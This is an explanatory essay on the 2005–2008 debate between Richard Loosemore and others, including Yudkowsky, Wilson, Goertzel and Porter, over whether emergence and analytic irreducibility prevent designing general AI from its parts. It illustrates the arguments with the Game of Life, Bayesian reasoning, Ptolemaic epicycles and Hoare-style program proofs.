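# Whether intelligence can be designed from its parts: the debate over emergence and analytic irreducibility

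## What emergence and irreducibility mean, and how the dispute began

Emergence occurs when many interacting parts produce behaviour that belongs to the whole system and to none of the parts alone. A tornado, for example, keeps its shape and course while the air in it comes and goes. Many people think that minds are emergent in some such sense. In 2005 Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, argued from this idea that engineers will probably fail if they design an intelligent machine part by part, working from a picture of what the finished machine should do. Several people who were trying to build intelligent machines disagreed, and the argument ran for about three years, mostly on two mailing lists. Much of it depends on what "emergence" and "irreducibility" mean, and people use both words loosely.

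### The Game of Life

The mathematician John Conway devised the Game of Life around 1970. It has no players and runs on a grid of square cells, each either live or dead. At every step, each cell's next state depends on its present state and those of its neighbours, the eight cells that touch it. A dead cell becomes live if exactly three of its neighbours are live. A live cell stays live if two or three of its neighbours are live, and otherwise it dies.

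That is a local rule: it fixes what a single part does in response to its own state and the parts it interacts with. Global behaviour is a regularity of the system as a whole, and the best-known example in Life is a pattern of five cells called the glider. Here it is over four steps, with live cells as # and the window held still:

```
start      step 1     step 2     step 3     step 4
. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
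. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
```

In the first step, the top cell and the cell at the left end of the row of three die because each has only one live neighbour. The dead cells directly above the left end of the row and directly below its middle each have three live neighbours, so they come to life. The other three cells survive. In each later step, two more cells die and two come to life, and after the fourth step the original shape is back, one cell lower and one cell further right.

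Cells in Life cannot move, and the rule includes nothing about motion or about objects with positions. Yet anyone watching the screen sees a thing travelling across it, and can work out, without tracking individual cells, that after 400 steps on an empty grid it will be 100 cells down and 100 across. Life enthusiasts have found many other patterns, including "guns" that give off a new glider at regular intervals and "eaters" that destroy any glider that hits them. Conway proved that these can serve as the parts of a working computer.

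### Weak and strong emergence

In *Weak Emergence* (1997), the philosopher Mark Bedau proposed a definition that fits cases like these. He considers a system whose parts change from one moment to the next according to a rule, and a property of the whole that consists entirely of the states of those parts. The property is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rule and the external conditions, but only by simulation. In a closed, deterministic system like Life, the external conditions are just the starting pattern, and simulating means applying the rule over and over. Bedau holds that even a being with unlimited powers of calculation would have to run the simulation, though it would finish faster.

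By that standard, a lone glider hardly qualifies, since checking four steps by hand is enough to predict its whole future. Bedau's harder example is the R pentomino, another five-cell pattern, which grows irregularly and scatters debris and gliders. Bedau knew of no way to find out whether it grows forever except to run it. When run, it settles down at step 1,103, having released six gliders.

The philosopher David Chalmers defines weak emergence differently. In *Varieties of Emergence* (2002), he calls a phenomenon weakly emergent when it is unexpected given the principles that govern its parts, and gliders are a clear case. In a 1990 note attached to the paper, he goes further and calls emergence a psychological property, because it depends on what an observer finds interesting and hard to deduce. If intelligence were emergent only in this weak sense, designers might learn to expect it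 through study, and Loosemore's warning would lose most of its force. Loosemore therefore needs a definition closer to Bedau's.

Strong emergence is a much bolder idea, which Chalmers applies to phenomena that nobody could deduce, even in principle, from the facts about the parts. He thinks consciousness is the only clear case, because a colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about the brain still could not deduce what it is like to see red. If he is right, physics needs extra laws to connect brain states with experience. Bedau considered a related notion, in which the whole acts on its parts with a causal power that does not come from them. He found it "uncomfortably like magic" and of no use to working scientists.

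The dispute over AI design concerns weak emergence, since nobody in it denied that the parts determine the whole. Ben Goertzel, one of the participants, defined an unpredictable emergent phenomenon as behaviour that one can in principle predict from the parts, but only with extreme computational effort. Loosemore used the term "global-local disconnect" for a situation in which the whole behaves in a regular way but no mathematical argument leads from the local rules to that regularity. Such a regularity is analytically irreducible, though one may still discover it by running the system and watching.

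Life has prompted at least one recent claim that the line between weak and strong is less clean than this. Schmickl (2022), in *Strong Emergence Arising from Weak Emergence*, found that simple models of the whole grid predict its large-scale behaviour well once someone has fitted them to simulation data, while a model built up from the cell rule fails badly, and so does one at an intermediate scale. A short calculation gives an idea of how wrong such a model can be. Suppose a fraction p of the cells is live, and ignore how they are arranged, so that each neighbour is live with probability p independently of the others. There are 56 ways to pick three neighbours out of eight and 28 ways to pick two. Adding up births and survivals, the live fraction one step later is

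28p³(1 − p)⁵(3 − p),

and a moderately full grid should then settle near p = 0.37. Real grids that start at random end up about 3 per cent live, because survival in Life depends almost entirely on arrangement. Still, anyone who applies the rule cell by cell gets the right figure, so nothing here is strongly emergent in Chalmers's sense. What fails is a short cut, and weak emergence is precisely the case in which one should expect short cuts to fail.

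### Chaos, computational irreducibility and unprovability

Early in the debate, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Loosemore's main opponent, asked for one useful technical result from chaos theory. In *The Relevance of Complex Systems*, Loosemore (2005) replied that chaos was not his subject and had no relevance to AI. People commonly confuse complexity with chaos, and often with unprovability too.

A system is chaotic when tiny differences in its starting conditions grow exponentially. This limits prediction because nobody can measure a starting point exactly, but a chaotic system can still have an exact formula. For example, take a number x between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replace it by 4x(1 − x). Two nearly equal starting values soon give very different results, as is typical of chaos, yet the value after n rounds is exactly sin²(2ⁿθ), where sin²θ is the starting value. The R pentomino's starting position,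 by contrast, is known exactly, so there is no measurement error to grow, but no formula for its later states is known. Bedau accordingly treats chaos as one source of weak emergence among others. Loosemore observed that most systems of many adaptive units either behave chaotically or freeze in a single state. He reserved the term "complex system" for the ones in between, whose overall behaviour is orderly although nobody can derive the order.

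The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can find its outcome much faster than by carrying out its steps. The orbit of a single planet around its star is reducible, because calculating the planet's position a million years from now takes about as much effort as calculating it for next year. The outcome of an irreducible process can still be calculated, but the effort grows roughly in proportion to how far ahead one looks.

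When a fact about a system is unprovable, running the system for longer may not settle it. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can decide, for every computer program, whether it will ever halt. Since a Life pattern can act as a computer, no general procedure can decide, for every pattern, whether it will ever die out. One can always learn what a pattern looks like at step one million by running it that far, but running it may never reveal whether it will eventually die out. For any consistent set of axioms rich enough to describe Life, some patterns survive forever but cannot be proved to do so from those axioms.

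Loosemore did not always keep the last two apart. In the 2005 message he appealed to a "post-Godel" view of mathematics. The logician Kurt Gödel had proved in 1931 that, for any given set of axioms, some truths of arithmetic cannot be proved from it. Loosemore also claimed that a function leading from Life's rule to a list of all its regular forms "does not exist". His practical argument does not need such strong claims, because a designer who has to build and run every candidate to learn what it does is already in the position he describes, whether or not some theorem rules out a better method.

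### Knowledge written by hand and knowledge from training

What counts as a part of an AI system, and who chooses it, depends on how the system is built. A programmer working by hand writes down what the system should know: a symbol for cats, a symbol for animals, a statement that cats are animals, perhaps a number for how certain that is, and rules for drawing conclusions. A neural network starts with no such statements. It consists of many simple units, each of which multiplies every signal it receives from other units by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and passes on a simple function of the total. The weights start out random. A training program feeds in an example, measures the error of the output as a single number, the loss, and calculates for every weight whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss. It then shifts each weight a little in the direction that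 lowers the loss, so that a weight w becomes w − η·∂L/∂w, where L is the loss and η a small step size. Training repeats this procedure, called gradient descent, many times. People choose the units, the loss and the examples, but not the role of any particular weight.

Chalmers used a similar contrast in his 1990 note. The behaviour of a program in COBOL, a language for business software, does not feel very emergent, because a programmer built its complexity into the way the pieces fit together. A neural network feels more emergent, because simple units in a simple arrangement produce something complicated. Today's leading AI systems are trained networks, whereas most of the designs at issue in 2005 relied more on structure that someone had worked out in advance.

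### The debate from 2005 to 2008

The first exchanges took place on SL4, a mailing list about superhuman machine intelligence, where Loosemore posted his opening statement on 7 September 2005. He and his opponents shared the goal of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can learn and act across the range of tasks people can. In a follow-up the next day, Loosemore denied that he thought AGI was impossible and said he thought there were other ways to reach it. By October he was describing one. He wanted software tools that would let a researcher who was not an expert programmer produce a hundred different designs for a cognitive system, give them all the same experience, compare their behavior, and move on to another hundred the following week.

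Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the non-profit Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. He wanted to build what he called Friendly AI, a machine whose designers could know before switching it on that its goals would stay good for people. He wrote that he had given up blind exploration and meant to understand exactly what he was doing before he did it. His standard for good reasoning was Bayesian, meaning that a reasoner should hold beliefs as probabilities and revise them by the laws of probability as evidence comes in. He had also published a plan of a mind's parts in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002), which divided a mind into five levels, from code through sensory modalities, concepts and thoughts to deliberation.

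Michael Wilson, who supported the Institute's work on verification, was looking for a design that would meet Yudkowsky's requirements and still run on real computers. In the thread *Is complex emergence necessary for AGI?*, Wilson (2005) wrote that designers needed to be sure the system's goals would stay within bounds, but didn't need to predict its particular thoughts or actions. He had built several small prototypes, including a problem solver based on genetic algorithms, which breed and select candidate solutions. But he admitted that he had no complete AGI to show. Nobody else in the debate had one either, so neither side could settle the dispute with a working example.

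A year later, Loosemore collected his posts in *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4* (2006). He included a postscript that softened the claim, saying that he saw overwhelming indications that a full Bayesian AGI would be a complex system, but that "it might not be the case". In 2007 he published the formal version, *Complex Systems, Artificial Intelligence and Theoretical Psychology*, in proceedings that Goertzel co-edited from a 2006 workshop on AGI.

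In autumn 2007 the discussion moved to the AGI list, a mailing list for people working on general intelligence. Loosemore complained there that readers had focused on the wrong half of his Life example. Loosemore (2007) wrote that the paper's question was whether Conway could have started from the patterns he wanted and worked back to a rule that produces them.

Goertzel was also an opponent, but unlike Yudkowsky he accepted much of the premise. *From Complexity to Creativity* (1997) presents his theory of mind, which draws on complex systems science. By 2007 he was developing Novamente, an AGI design backed by a company of the same name. In a message quoted and endorsed by Ratcliff, another member of the list, Goertzel agreed that such a system contains a lot of complexity and that its designers could probably never tune all its settings from outside, but he argued that a well-built system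 would tune itself.

Ed Porter was working out his own design, roughly like Novamente, in which most of the structure would come from recorded experience. In December 2007 he argued that this experience would act as millions of "guiding hands" to keep the system's behaviour sensible. He wanted to start building at once, on machines costing between $10,000 and $100,000, and find the faults along the way. Loosemore replied that some early design choices rule out full intelligence, however much one adjusts them later. He said the safest way to avoid those choices was to stay close to human cognition, since evolution had already found a design that worked.

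Abram Demski joined the debate in March 2008, approaching it from mathematical logic. He was more interested in finding out which parts of the problem allow proofs than in defending a particular machine. He granted that intelligence involves irreducible computation but doubted that Loosemore's conclusion followed. He thought proofs could still address the broad statement of the problem, such as what a universal learner should assume before seeing any evidence, while the approximations any real machine must make might well require experiment.

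## The case that intelligence cannot be derived from its local rules

Loosemore made his case piecemeal, in mailing-list messages, blog posts and replies to critics, and the emphasis shifted as he went. Put in order, it has five steps:

1. Many systems of adaptive, interacting parts show a global-local disconnect.
2. What these systems have in common lies in their mechanisms, meaning the way the parts affect one another, and not in the kind of behaviour they produce.
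3. Every serious design for an AGI contains mechanisms of this sort, above all once the machine has to learn its own concepts.
4. One should therefore expect a global-local disconnect in a working AGI.
5. If there is one, a designer cannot start from the behaviour wanted and work out which local rules would produce it.

Steps 1 and 2 are generalisations from systems that people have observed running, and step 3 is a generalisation from designs that existed mostly on paper. Steps 4 and 5 are inferences, and neither follows strictly from the steps before it.

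### From complex systems to AI designs

For the first step, Loosemore relied on the experience of people who simulate large collections of simple units that exchange messages and adapt. Besides the disconnect, he reported that systems with very different local rules often show the same global patterns. Someone who sees a familiar pattern in a brain therefore cannot tell which rule produces it, but a builder needs only one rule that gives the right behaviour and has more chances of finding one if many do.

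Loosemore put the second step most clearly in March 2008, in a comment on Demski's blog. Demski had located the irreducible part of intelligence in tasks like planning, where a program must search through possibilities because no formula gives the best plan directly. Loosemore rejected this apparent support because, if the problem lay in particular high-level tasks, anyone could reply that planning programs keep improving and that he was just pessimistic about the pace. His claim was about the lower-level mechanisms that drive a system. He suggested that a census of all the systems people have called complex would show these mechanisms to be "tangled and nonlinear", with units that depend on one another in ways no clean equation captures. He admitted that this common element was very hard to define, and that no fixed set of features always produces complexity.

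Such a census shows how many systems already known to be complex have tangled mechanisms, but a designer needs to know how many systems with tangled mechanisms turn out to be complex. Suppose that 95 out of 100 complex systems have tangled mechanisms. If only 5 other tangled systems exist, and those behave predictably, a designer should be very worried. If there are 5,000 of them, fewer than 2 per cent of tangled systems are complex. Few people publish studies of the emergent properties of machines that behaved as expected, so the census could easily miss such cases. Loosemore did also argue from mechanisms to complexity. In his follow-up of September 2005, he had an imaginary complexity theorist report that whenever people put this kind of adaptive mechanism into a system, it becomes chaotic, dead or complex, but he gave no count of such systems.

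Loosemore supported the third step by arguing that designs drift towards such mechanisms whether or not their designers want them. Some designers deny it, he wrote to Demski, but usually only because they avoid discussing how their systems develop. A program can look tidy as long as the programmer supplies its concepts, for example by deciding that a certain symbol means "cat". Once the machine has to form its own symbols and connect them with things in the world, which AI researchers call the grounding problem, it needs machinery that changes with experience. Loosemore thought this machinery might need more intelligence than the reasoning engine it served. Yudkowsky agreed that Bayesians had often skipped the problem, and remembered snorting when he read the physicist E. T. Jaynes on a reasoning "robot" that came with its hypotheses already formulated. But he did not agree that the problem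 was beyond Bayesian methods, and said he had written about it at length in his plan of a mind's levels.

Loosemore gave a more specific example in his comments on Novamente, Goertzel's design. A rule of inference is supposed to guarantee that true premises give true conclusions, but it doesn't settle which conclusions are worth drawing. A system with 1,000 statements has 499,500 pairs to try combining, and every new conclusion adds more, so some other mechanism has to choose among them. Loosemore argued that this control mechanism really governs the intelligence of the whole system, and that the soundness of the inference rules gives no assurance that it will work well. A controller that learns from its past successes would also be the sort of adaptive part that worried him. Goertzel did not deny that his design had such parts.

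If step 4 is right, the disconnect may not show up early. Loosemore expected a system with a few well-structured pieces of knowledge to run comfortably for a while and then gradually seize up. He compared it to laying flat tiles on a gently curved surface, where the trouble can come late. On a dome with a radius of 100 metres, a ring of tiles 10 metres from the top, measured along the surface, is about 10 centimetres shorter than the same ring on a flat floor, which would be nearly 63 metres around. A careful tiler could absorb that difference in the joints. At 100 metres from the top, the ring is short by almost 100 metres out of 628. Laying each tile more carefully would not help, because no particular tile is at fault. Loosemore thought that the complex systems problem would likewise not appear as a separate fault that a project could assign its best people to fix.

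Step 5 moves from prediction to design. A designer who cannot calculate what a set of rules will do also cannot calculate which rules would produce a desired behaviour, so a rule chosen because it resembles that behaviour is a guess. This is fair, but it does not show that designers have no other way to find good rules, or that they must use rules whose effects they cannot calculate. Most of Loosemore's opponents disagreed with him on one of these two points.

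### Memory, development, identity and nonlinearity

In April 2008, Loosemore tried on his blog to say more exactly what makes a mechanism dangerous. He listed four features, each phrased as a question about how a system's parts behave. The examples here are new.

- Memory: does the part use stored information about the past when it decides what to do now? A trader who was cheated last year may refuse a good offer today.
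- Development: does the part change its character over time? The junctions between nerve cells grow stronger or weaker with use.
- Identity: does the result of an interaction depend on which individuals take part, as well as on their type? The outcome of a quarrel between two baboons depends on which two they are and who their allies are.
- Nonlinearity: are the functions that describe the part's behaviour deeply nonlinear? A nerve cell stays silent below a certain level of input and fires above it, so doubling the input may change nothing or everything.

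He wrote that "these four characteristics are enough" and challenged readers to find a system in physics or engineering that anybody understands and whose components interact in all four ways.

A case where the derivation does work helps to explain the choice of features. Take a gas of N molecules, each of mass m, in a cubic box with sides of length L. A molecule that approaches one wall at speed v bounces back and gives the wall a momentum of 2mv. It returns after a time 2L/v, so on average it pushes on the wall with a force of mv²/L. Adding up all the molecules and dividing by the area of the wall gives the pressure:

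p = Nm⟨v²⟩/L³

where ⟨v²⟩ is the average of v² over the molecules. The bounce is local and the pressure is global, and a few lines of algebra connect them. But every line needs one of Loosemore's features to be missing. The pushes simply add up because the molecules of an ideal gas ignore one another. One value of m serves for all of them because they have no individual identity, and it stays the same because they do not develop. Each bounce depends only on the present speed because molecules have no memory. A stock market has traders in place of molecules, and nobody has a comparable derivation for a crash.

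The Game of Life has only one of the four features on the list, nonlinearity. A cell keeps no record of its past beyond its present state, never changes its rule, and treats all its neighbours alike. Yet Life was Loosemore's favourite example of a global-local disconnect, so the other three features cannot be necessary for one. Porter also doubted that the four features were sufficient.

### Porter's counterexamples

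Porter answered within hours of the announcement. He was sure that many AI systems had all four features and had worked more or less as planned, "with a little experimentation thrown in". He admitted that he could not think of one offhand.

Loosemore replied that same evening that his claim was that working narrow systems cannot be extended into general ones, not that narrow AI could not work. He wrote that researchers had hidden the effects of complexity by "mollycoddling" their systems, never letting them run for long, operate in general environments, or ground their own symbols. Once a machine was on its own for a lifetime, he argued, the four features would dominate.

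By then Porter had thought of some names. One was Soar, a program architecture by John Laird and others that uses one set of mechanisms for many kinds of problem. When Soar gets stuck, it searches for a solution and stores the result as a new rule, so it both remembers and develops. Another was LIDA, by Stan Franklin, in which pieces of information compete for attention and the winner is sent to the rest of the system. Porter thought both could fairly be called general, because they applied a common way of learning and acting to very different tasks. Loosemore held that nobody had yet delivered a fully functioning AGI, so anything already built must be narrow.

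Porter's largest example was Google's search system. He wrote that it had run for about a decade and stayed remarkably stable while adapting its indexes to more information than many AGIs might meet in a lifetime. He matched it to each feature on the list, writing that it stored information, that its indexes changed, that it distinguished individual users to place advertisements, and that much of its decision-making was nonlinear.

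This is weaker than it looks, because Loosemore's question was about components that interact in these ways. The users Google distinguishes are not components of its index, and a growing index is very different from a population of parts that keep changing one another. Porter himself acknowledged that Google was less likely to run into trouble than some AGIs. Soar comes closer, since the rules it has learned affect which rules it learns next.

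Still, Porter got the better of the exchange on one point. The reply significantly narrowed the claim, from any natural or engineered system in the blog post to only very large and general ones. Porter noticed that Loosemore had not indicated how large a system must be, or how much of each feature it must have, before design fails. Without such a threshold, any success can be dismissed as too small to matter. Porter agreed that getting all the parts of a big system to work together automatically was the one really large problem he knew of, apart from obtaining the hardware and the tools to program it. But he wrote that he had thought so for years, and could not see that Loosemore had added anything except more doubt about whether people are clever enough to solve it.

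The restatement still has some testable content, though. It implies that designs that do well in restricted settings will fail when they run for a long time, in open surroundings, with concepts of their own.

### Bayesian designs and the epicycles

Loosemore's first target in 2005 was the Bayesian approach, whose supporters proposed to build a machine that was Bayesian as a whole from local mechanisms that were also Bayesian. He argued that nothing in the study of complex systems encourages this, because the global behaviour of such systems tends to look very different from their local rules. He said a machine that was Bayesian at both levels would be "an utter freak". He thought Occam's razor, the preference for simpler assumptions, was a reason not to believe in such a machine before anybody had built one.

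He compared the Bayesians with the followers of Ptolemy, the astronomer of the second century. In Ptolemy's system a planet travels round a small circle, the epicycle, while the centre of that circle travels round a larger one. Later astronomers could always add another circle if the fit was poor. In modern notation, the position after time t is

z(t) = r₁e^(iω₁t) + r₂e^(iω₂t) + … + rₙe^(iωₙt)

where each term is one circle, r gives its size and starting angle, and ω its speed. With enough terms, a sum like this can follow any smooth closed path as closely as one likes. A good fit is therefore no evidence that planets are carried round on circles, only that the astronomer used enough of them.

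Yudkowsky answered the comparison by betting that if Loosemore named three subtleties of real intelligence, he could describe how a Bayesian reasoner with infinite computing power would handle them. He had in mind AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that weighs every computable hypothesis about its surroundings. Loosemore thought this undermined Yudkowsky's case. A Ptolemaic astronomer with infinitely many epicycles could have made the same offer, but a formalism that can describe any behaviour need not be the mechanism that produces it.

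Yudkowsky replied that the comparison reversed the roles. In his view, probability theory corresponded to the ellipses, and the shortcuts in a real machine corresponded to the epicycles. Ellipses are better than epicycles because they are simpler. If planets moved in ellipses but calculating them took too much computation, astronomers would have to use epicycles as approximations, but they should remember what they were approximating.

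Loosemore did not think this affected his argument, because he had no particular task in mind that an infinitely powerful Bayesian machine would fail. He likened his position to that of Copernicus, who put the Sun in the centre. He quoted an astronomy textbook according to which no observation at the time favoured Copernicus over Ptolemy, and the new model needed at least as many circles as the old. Copernicus could appeal only to its elegance. The precedent is slightly uncomfortable for Loosemore, because Copernicus had a rival model to show, while Loosemore refused to discuss his alternative until people had understood the criticism. Copernicus's model also won acceptance only after Kepler had replaced its circles with ellipses that fitted observations better.

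The mathematics partly supports the Bayesians on the narrower question of freaks. In a Bayesian network, each part holds only the probabilities of one fact given a few others, and multiplying the parts together gives a single consistent set of beliefs about everything in the network, so the local and the global have the same character. But a full table of beliefs about 100 yes-or-no facts has about 10³⁰ entries. A network stores them far more compactly, yet no known method draws exact conclusions from every such network in a reasonable time. A real machine has to approximate, and it must also find its own facts to have beliefs about. Loosemore's imaginary theorist anticipated this. He asks not to be given more proofs that the Bayesian core is free of complexity, because the complexity will be in whatever one has to add to make the core work in a real computer that learns.

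The charge fits some Bayesians better than others. In the message that contained his bet, Yudkowsky also wrote that people who understood the subject used probability theory to measure the power of an intelligence, much as an aircraft designer needs to know how to measure lift. He added that knowing how to measure success was not enough to succeed. Someone who holds this view is not assuming that each part of the machine must itself be a small Bayesian reasoner.

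### The concept-builders

In 2008 Loosemore gave the AGI list an invented example of what the local rules of a mind might be like, having so far said only what they would probably not be like. In his example, evolution produced a mechanism he called the concept-builder while improving simple nervous systems. Concept-builders constantly compete with one another, and most are inactive at any given moment. Some produce new concept-builders, and some attach to a small cluster of others and fixate on their activity.

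Anyone looking inside would still see a good deal of order. One unit would appear to stand for "chair" and another for "upside-down". When units produced a new one, two concepts would seem to have combined into a third. An engineer might well build a clean version in which every unit has a precise meaning and new ones arise by a definite procedure. The fighting would seem like waste that evolution had not removed.

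In Loosemore's story, the clean version fails because the original depended on the fighting. He compared the original to an ecology, which stays in balance although no species cooperates with another. He thought many people missed how little disorder the example needs. The system could be 99 per cent understandable and still lose most of its intelligence without the other 1 per cent, which serves no visible purpose. His comment to Demski had similarly described a few "funky mechanisms" that maintain quantities with no meaning at the level of thought, yet hold the system together. By 2013 he was calling human cognition a "partial complex system", which fits this milder view.

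Life contains a small real case of the same thing. Its rule has 18 entries, because a cell can be live or dead and can have anything from 0 to 8 live neighbours. Change just one, so that a live cell with three live neighbours now dies, and start with the same glider as before:

```
start      step 1     step 2     step 3
. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . # .    # . . .    . . . .    . . . .
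# # # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . . .
. . . .    . # . .    . . . .    . . . .
```

It is gone in three steps, even though seventeen of the eighteen entries are intact and nothing about the missing one suggests a link to movement.

With Life, the repair is easy because there are only 2¹⁸ = 262,144 rules of this type, and a computer could try them all. But if a cell's next state can depend on exactly which neighbours are live, and not just on how many, a rule must cover 512 situations. There are then 2⁵¹² possible rules, about 10¹⁵⁴, which is too many for any computer to try. Loosemore had this larger kind of search in mind. He wrote that there would be "no relationship at all" between what the missing mechanisms had to achieve and what they looked like, so a builder might as well go through every possible mechanism in order. Worse, there might be no addition that could rescue a clean design.

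### Three choices for a builder

If intelligence is like this, Loosemore saw three ways to try to build it. One is to build the clean version and hope it works, which he said many AI researchers were doing, but in the situation he described it never does.

Another approach is to build the clean version and then look for whatever is missing. Loosemore put Goertzel in this group and called its members more enlightened. He thought the approach could conceivably succeed, but that it might take a computer the size of a planet and as much time as evolution took, and that even a billionth of that effort would be far too much. He gave no calculation for this. Nervous systems are roughly 600 million years old, and a billionth of that is about seven months, so whether the effort is too much depends almost entirely on the size of the computer. It also depends on the search being blind. Evolution kept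 small changes to animals that already worked instead of searching through every possible mechanism, which is possible only if a slightly better mechanism makes some detectable difference. Loosemore's example stipulates that the engineer gets no such hint, and whether real minds are like that is an empirical question.

The remaining option, which he had already urged on Porter, is to stay close to human cognition and make up the difference by adjusting parameters. The experiments he wanted would start from there. John Rose, whose question had prompted the example, was not persuaded. He pointed out that a monkey's brain is already close to a human one, and he doubted that a simulation could get any closer. He also thought that there were probably workable designs that evolution had never reached, and that people have tools and shared knowledge that evolution lacked. The monkey is a good objection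 because, if a small percentage of strange machinery can be decisive, a copy that leaves out a small percentage may be worthless, and its maker has no way to tell which details matter.

### A risk and not a proof

Loosemore ended the concept-builder message by saying that his argument was "about risks, not about certainties". He asked how likely it was that all intelligent systems are complex systems, and what would happen if researchers ignored that possibility and it turned out to be real. He concluded that they should assume the worst. The formal 2007 paper is similarly guarded, and calls it "arguable" that intelligent systems must involve some complexity. On the mailing lists he was sometimes bolder, as when he told Yudkowsky that absolute guarantees of a friendly machine were impossible.

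An argument from risk needs estimates, even rough ones. Let p be the probability that the complex systems problem is real, a the chance that a clean design succeeds if it is not, and b the chance that imitating the human mind succeeds. If cost and time are set aside, imitation is the better bet when

b > (1 − p)a.

If a is 0.5, imitation is the better choice when its chance of success, b, is above 5 per cent for a p of 0.9, or above 40 per cent for a p of 0.2. Loosemore argued at length that p is high but said much less about b, and Rose's monkey is a reason to think b might be low. It would also be odd for every group to take the same approach when they can try different ones.

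He added that nobody would ever know exactly how large the risk was, so researchers would have to choose without knowing it. Failure would not settle the question, since people can always blame it on a lack of work, and he believed they had been doing so for fifty years. Success could settle it, depending on how the system worked. In 2005 his imaginary theorist had asked the Bayesians for a working system that creates increasingly abstract concepts, in fields far from its original programming, through contact with a rich environment. The system could not contain any code liable to make it complex. A machine that met the whole demand would refute step 4, but one that formed such concepts with the help of tangled, adaptive mechanisms would not, and the question would then be how its builders had found the right mechanisms.

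## The reply from formal design: use parts that combine predictably

Yudkowsky and Wilson rejected Loosemore's assumption that a designer has to work with parts whose combined effect nobody can calculate. They argued that engineers could choose parts that combine in a known way. They also suspected that people talked about emergence to avoid finding out how intelligence works. Yudkowsky developed that suspicion in two essays in 2007, two years after his first exchange with Loosemore.

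### What the word "emergence" explains

In *The Futility of Emergence*, Yudkowsky objects to treating "emergence" as an explanation in itself. He accepts that chemistry emerges from interactions between atoms, because physicists have a detailed model of those interactions that anyone can judge on its merits. But people also call intelligence an emergent phenomenon without giving any such model. The usual definition of emergence, high-level behaviour that arises from many low-level elements, fits everything larger than a quark, so learning that intelligence is emergent in that sense doesn't help anyone predict anything new. Yudkowsky suggests deleting the word "emergent" from such sentences, or replacing it with "magic", and checking whether we learn any less from them.

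*Reply to The Futility of Emergence* points out that "consciousness is an emergent phenomenon" tells us more than "consciousness is a phenomenon", since it traces consciousness to interactions among simpler things that lack it. This is right, but it doesn't help a designer much. Bedau's definition is more useful because it rules something out. The pressure of a gas can be derived from the motion of its molecules in a few lines of algebra, so it isn't weakly emergent, while the growth of the R pentomino is, as far as anyone knows. Calling a behaviour weakly emergent implies that nobody will find a short cut to predicting it, so one good derivation would prove the label wrong.

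Loosemore used the idea in this narrower way. He predicted that clean designs would fail, but he never offered emergence as an explanation of intelligence. The essay's criticism therefore applies more to people who expect a mind to appear once they have connected enough parts. But Loosemore still needed to give his critics an example of complex systems research that had produced useful knowledge about minds. Wilson had complained in 2005 that the field produced a lot of hype, a little interesting mathematics and very few theories that predicted anything in other fields. He said that evidence would easily change his mind, but that nobody had supplied any. Some people who work on AI safety still feel this way. *Complex systems research as a field (and its relevance to AI Alignment)*, a later online discussion, opens with one participant's strong suspicion that this kind of thinking "is usually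 a trap".

### Artificial Addition

Yudkowsky's other essay, *Artificial Addition*, is a parable about people who evolved the ability to add but don't know how they do it. Experts build their calculators by typing in facts such as "seven plus six is thirteen", for numbers up to a hundred, so the calculators return an error for two hundred plus two hundred.

The parable works because the reader knows the method these people are missing, which is to add column by column. A table of sums for every pair of numbers from 0 to 100 needs 10,201 entries, and one that goes up to a million needs about a trillion. A child who adds column by column needs only 200 entries, two for each pair of digits (with and without a carried 1), and can then add numbers of any length.

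Everyone in the story has a plan for doing without that insight. They want to enter more facts, let the machine learn from sets of apples, have it read the Web, copy evolution, scan a brain, or wait for computers as powerful as brains. One of them wants to make arithmetic "emerge" and to accept that complex systems are unpredictable. Another wants to train neural networks that will add without anyone understanding how. Yudkowsky complains that none of them is looking for the missing insight. He thinks that calling arithmetic emergent or unknowable lets people avoid admitting that they don't understand something they could.

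The second half of that does apply to Loosemore, who had written that the function leading from Life's rule to its regular forms "does not exist". In the 2005 message Loosemore was answering, Yudkowsky had already mocked the idea that a 21st-century person could know the limits of mathematics.

Yudkowsky gave reasoning about burglar alarms as a real case. An alarm suggests a burglar, but news of a small earthquake makes a burglar unlikely again. In ordinary logic, new premises never cancel an old conclusion, and researchers invented dozens of special logics to get round this. Probability theory handles such reversals easily. Suppose that burglaries and small earthquakes each happen on one night in a thousand, independently, and that the alarm goes off only on those nights. When it rings, the chance of a burglary is about 50 per cent. When the owner hears about an earthquake, that chance falls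 back to one in a thousand, because the earthquake already explains the alarm. Judea Pearl's work on networks of probabilities made this kind of reasoning systematic, and Yudkowsky expected general intelligence to need similar insights.

The parable has been a poor forecast. Yudkowsky wrote, "Until you know your idea will work, it won't," but today's language models can add, and they are neural networks that learned from enormous amounts of text, much of it from the Web. In at least one case, researchers analyzed a small network that had already learned a form of addition, and only then understood its method.

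A reader commenting on the essay gave a better reason to want understanding first. Yudkowsky had compared his opponents to people shooting at a target blindfolded, and the reader replied that AGI is William Tell's target, where a near miss could be very unfortunate. This reason applies even if blind shots sometimes hit, and it is close to Wilson's.

### Keeping one property within bounds

Wilson wanted predictability for the sake of safety. He thought that a machine's goals would drift unless the design prevented it, and that people who feel sure something will work, but have no technical argument for it, are usually wrong. But he required only that the whole system's goals stay within a certain region, and he was otherwise "happy to have all kinds of emergence".

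He restricted how components may interact. He wrote that rational components put together in a rational framework form a rational whole, which can then serve as a component of something bigger.

Programmers have a well-developed version of this idea, which goes back to rules that the computer scientist Tony Hoare published in 1969. Write {P} A {Q} to mean that if condition P holds before program A runs, and A finishes, then Q holds afterwards. The rule for running two programs in turn is:

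from {P} A {Q} and {Q} B {R}, conclude {P} A; B {R}

The proof is short. If P holds when A starts, Q holds when A finishes. B then starts with Q holding, which is the condition it needs, so R holds when B finishes.

For example, let A sort a list of a million names, and let B find a name by looking at the middle of the list, discarding the half that can't contain it, and repeating. P is that the list contains a million names, Q is that it contains the same names in alphabetical order, and R is that B has given the name's correct position. The proof doesn't depend on how A sorts, so nobody needs to understand A's method as long as someone has shown that it leaves the list in order.

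A system of ten parts, each with 1,000 possible states, has 10³⁰ joint states, far too many to examine. But if each part has its own entry and exit conditions, and each part's exit condition matches the next part's entry condition, ten separate proofs are enough, one for each part.

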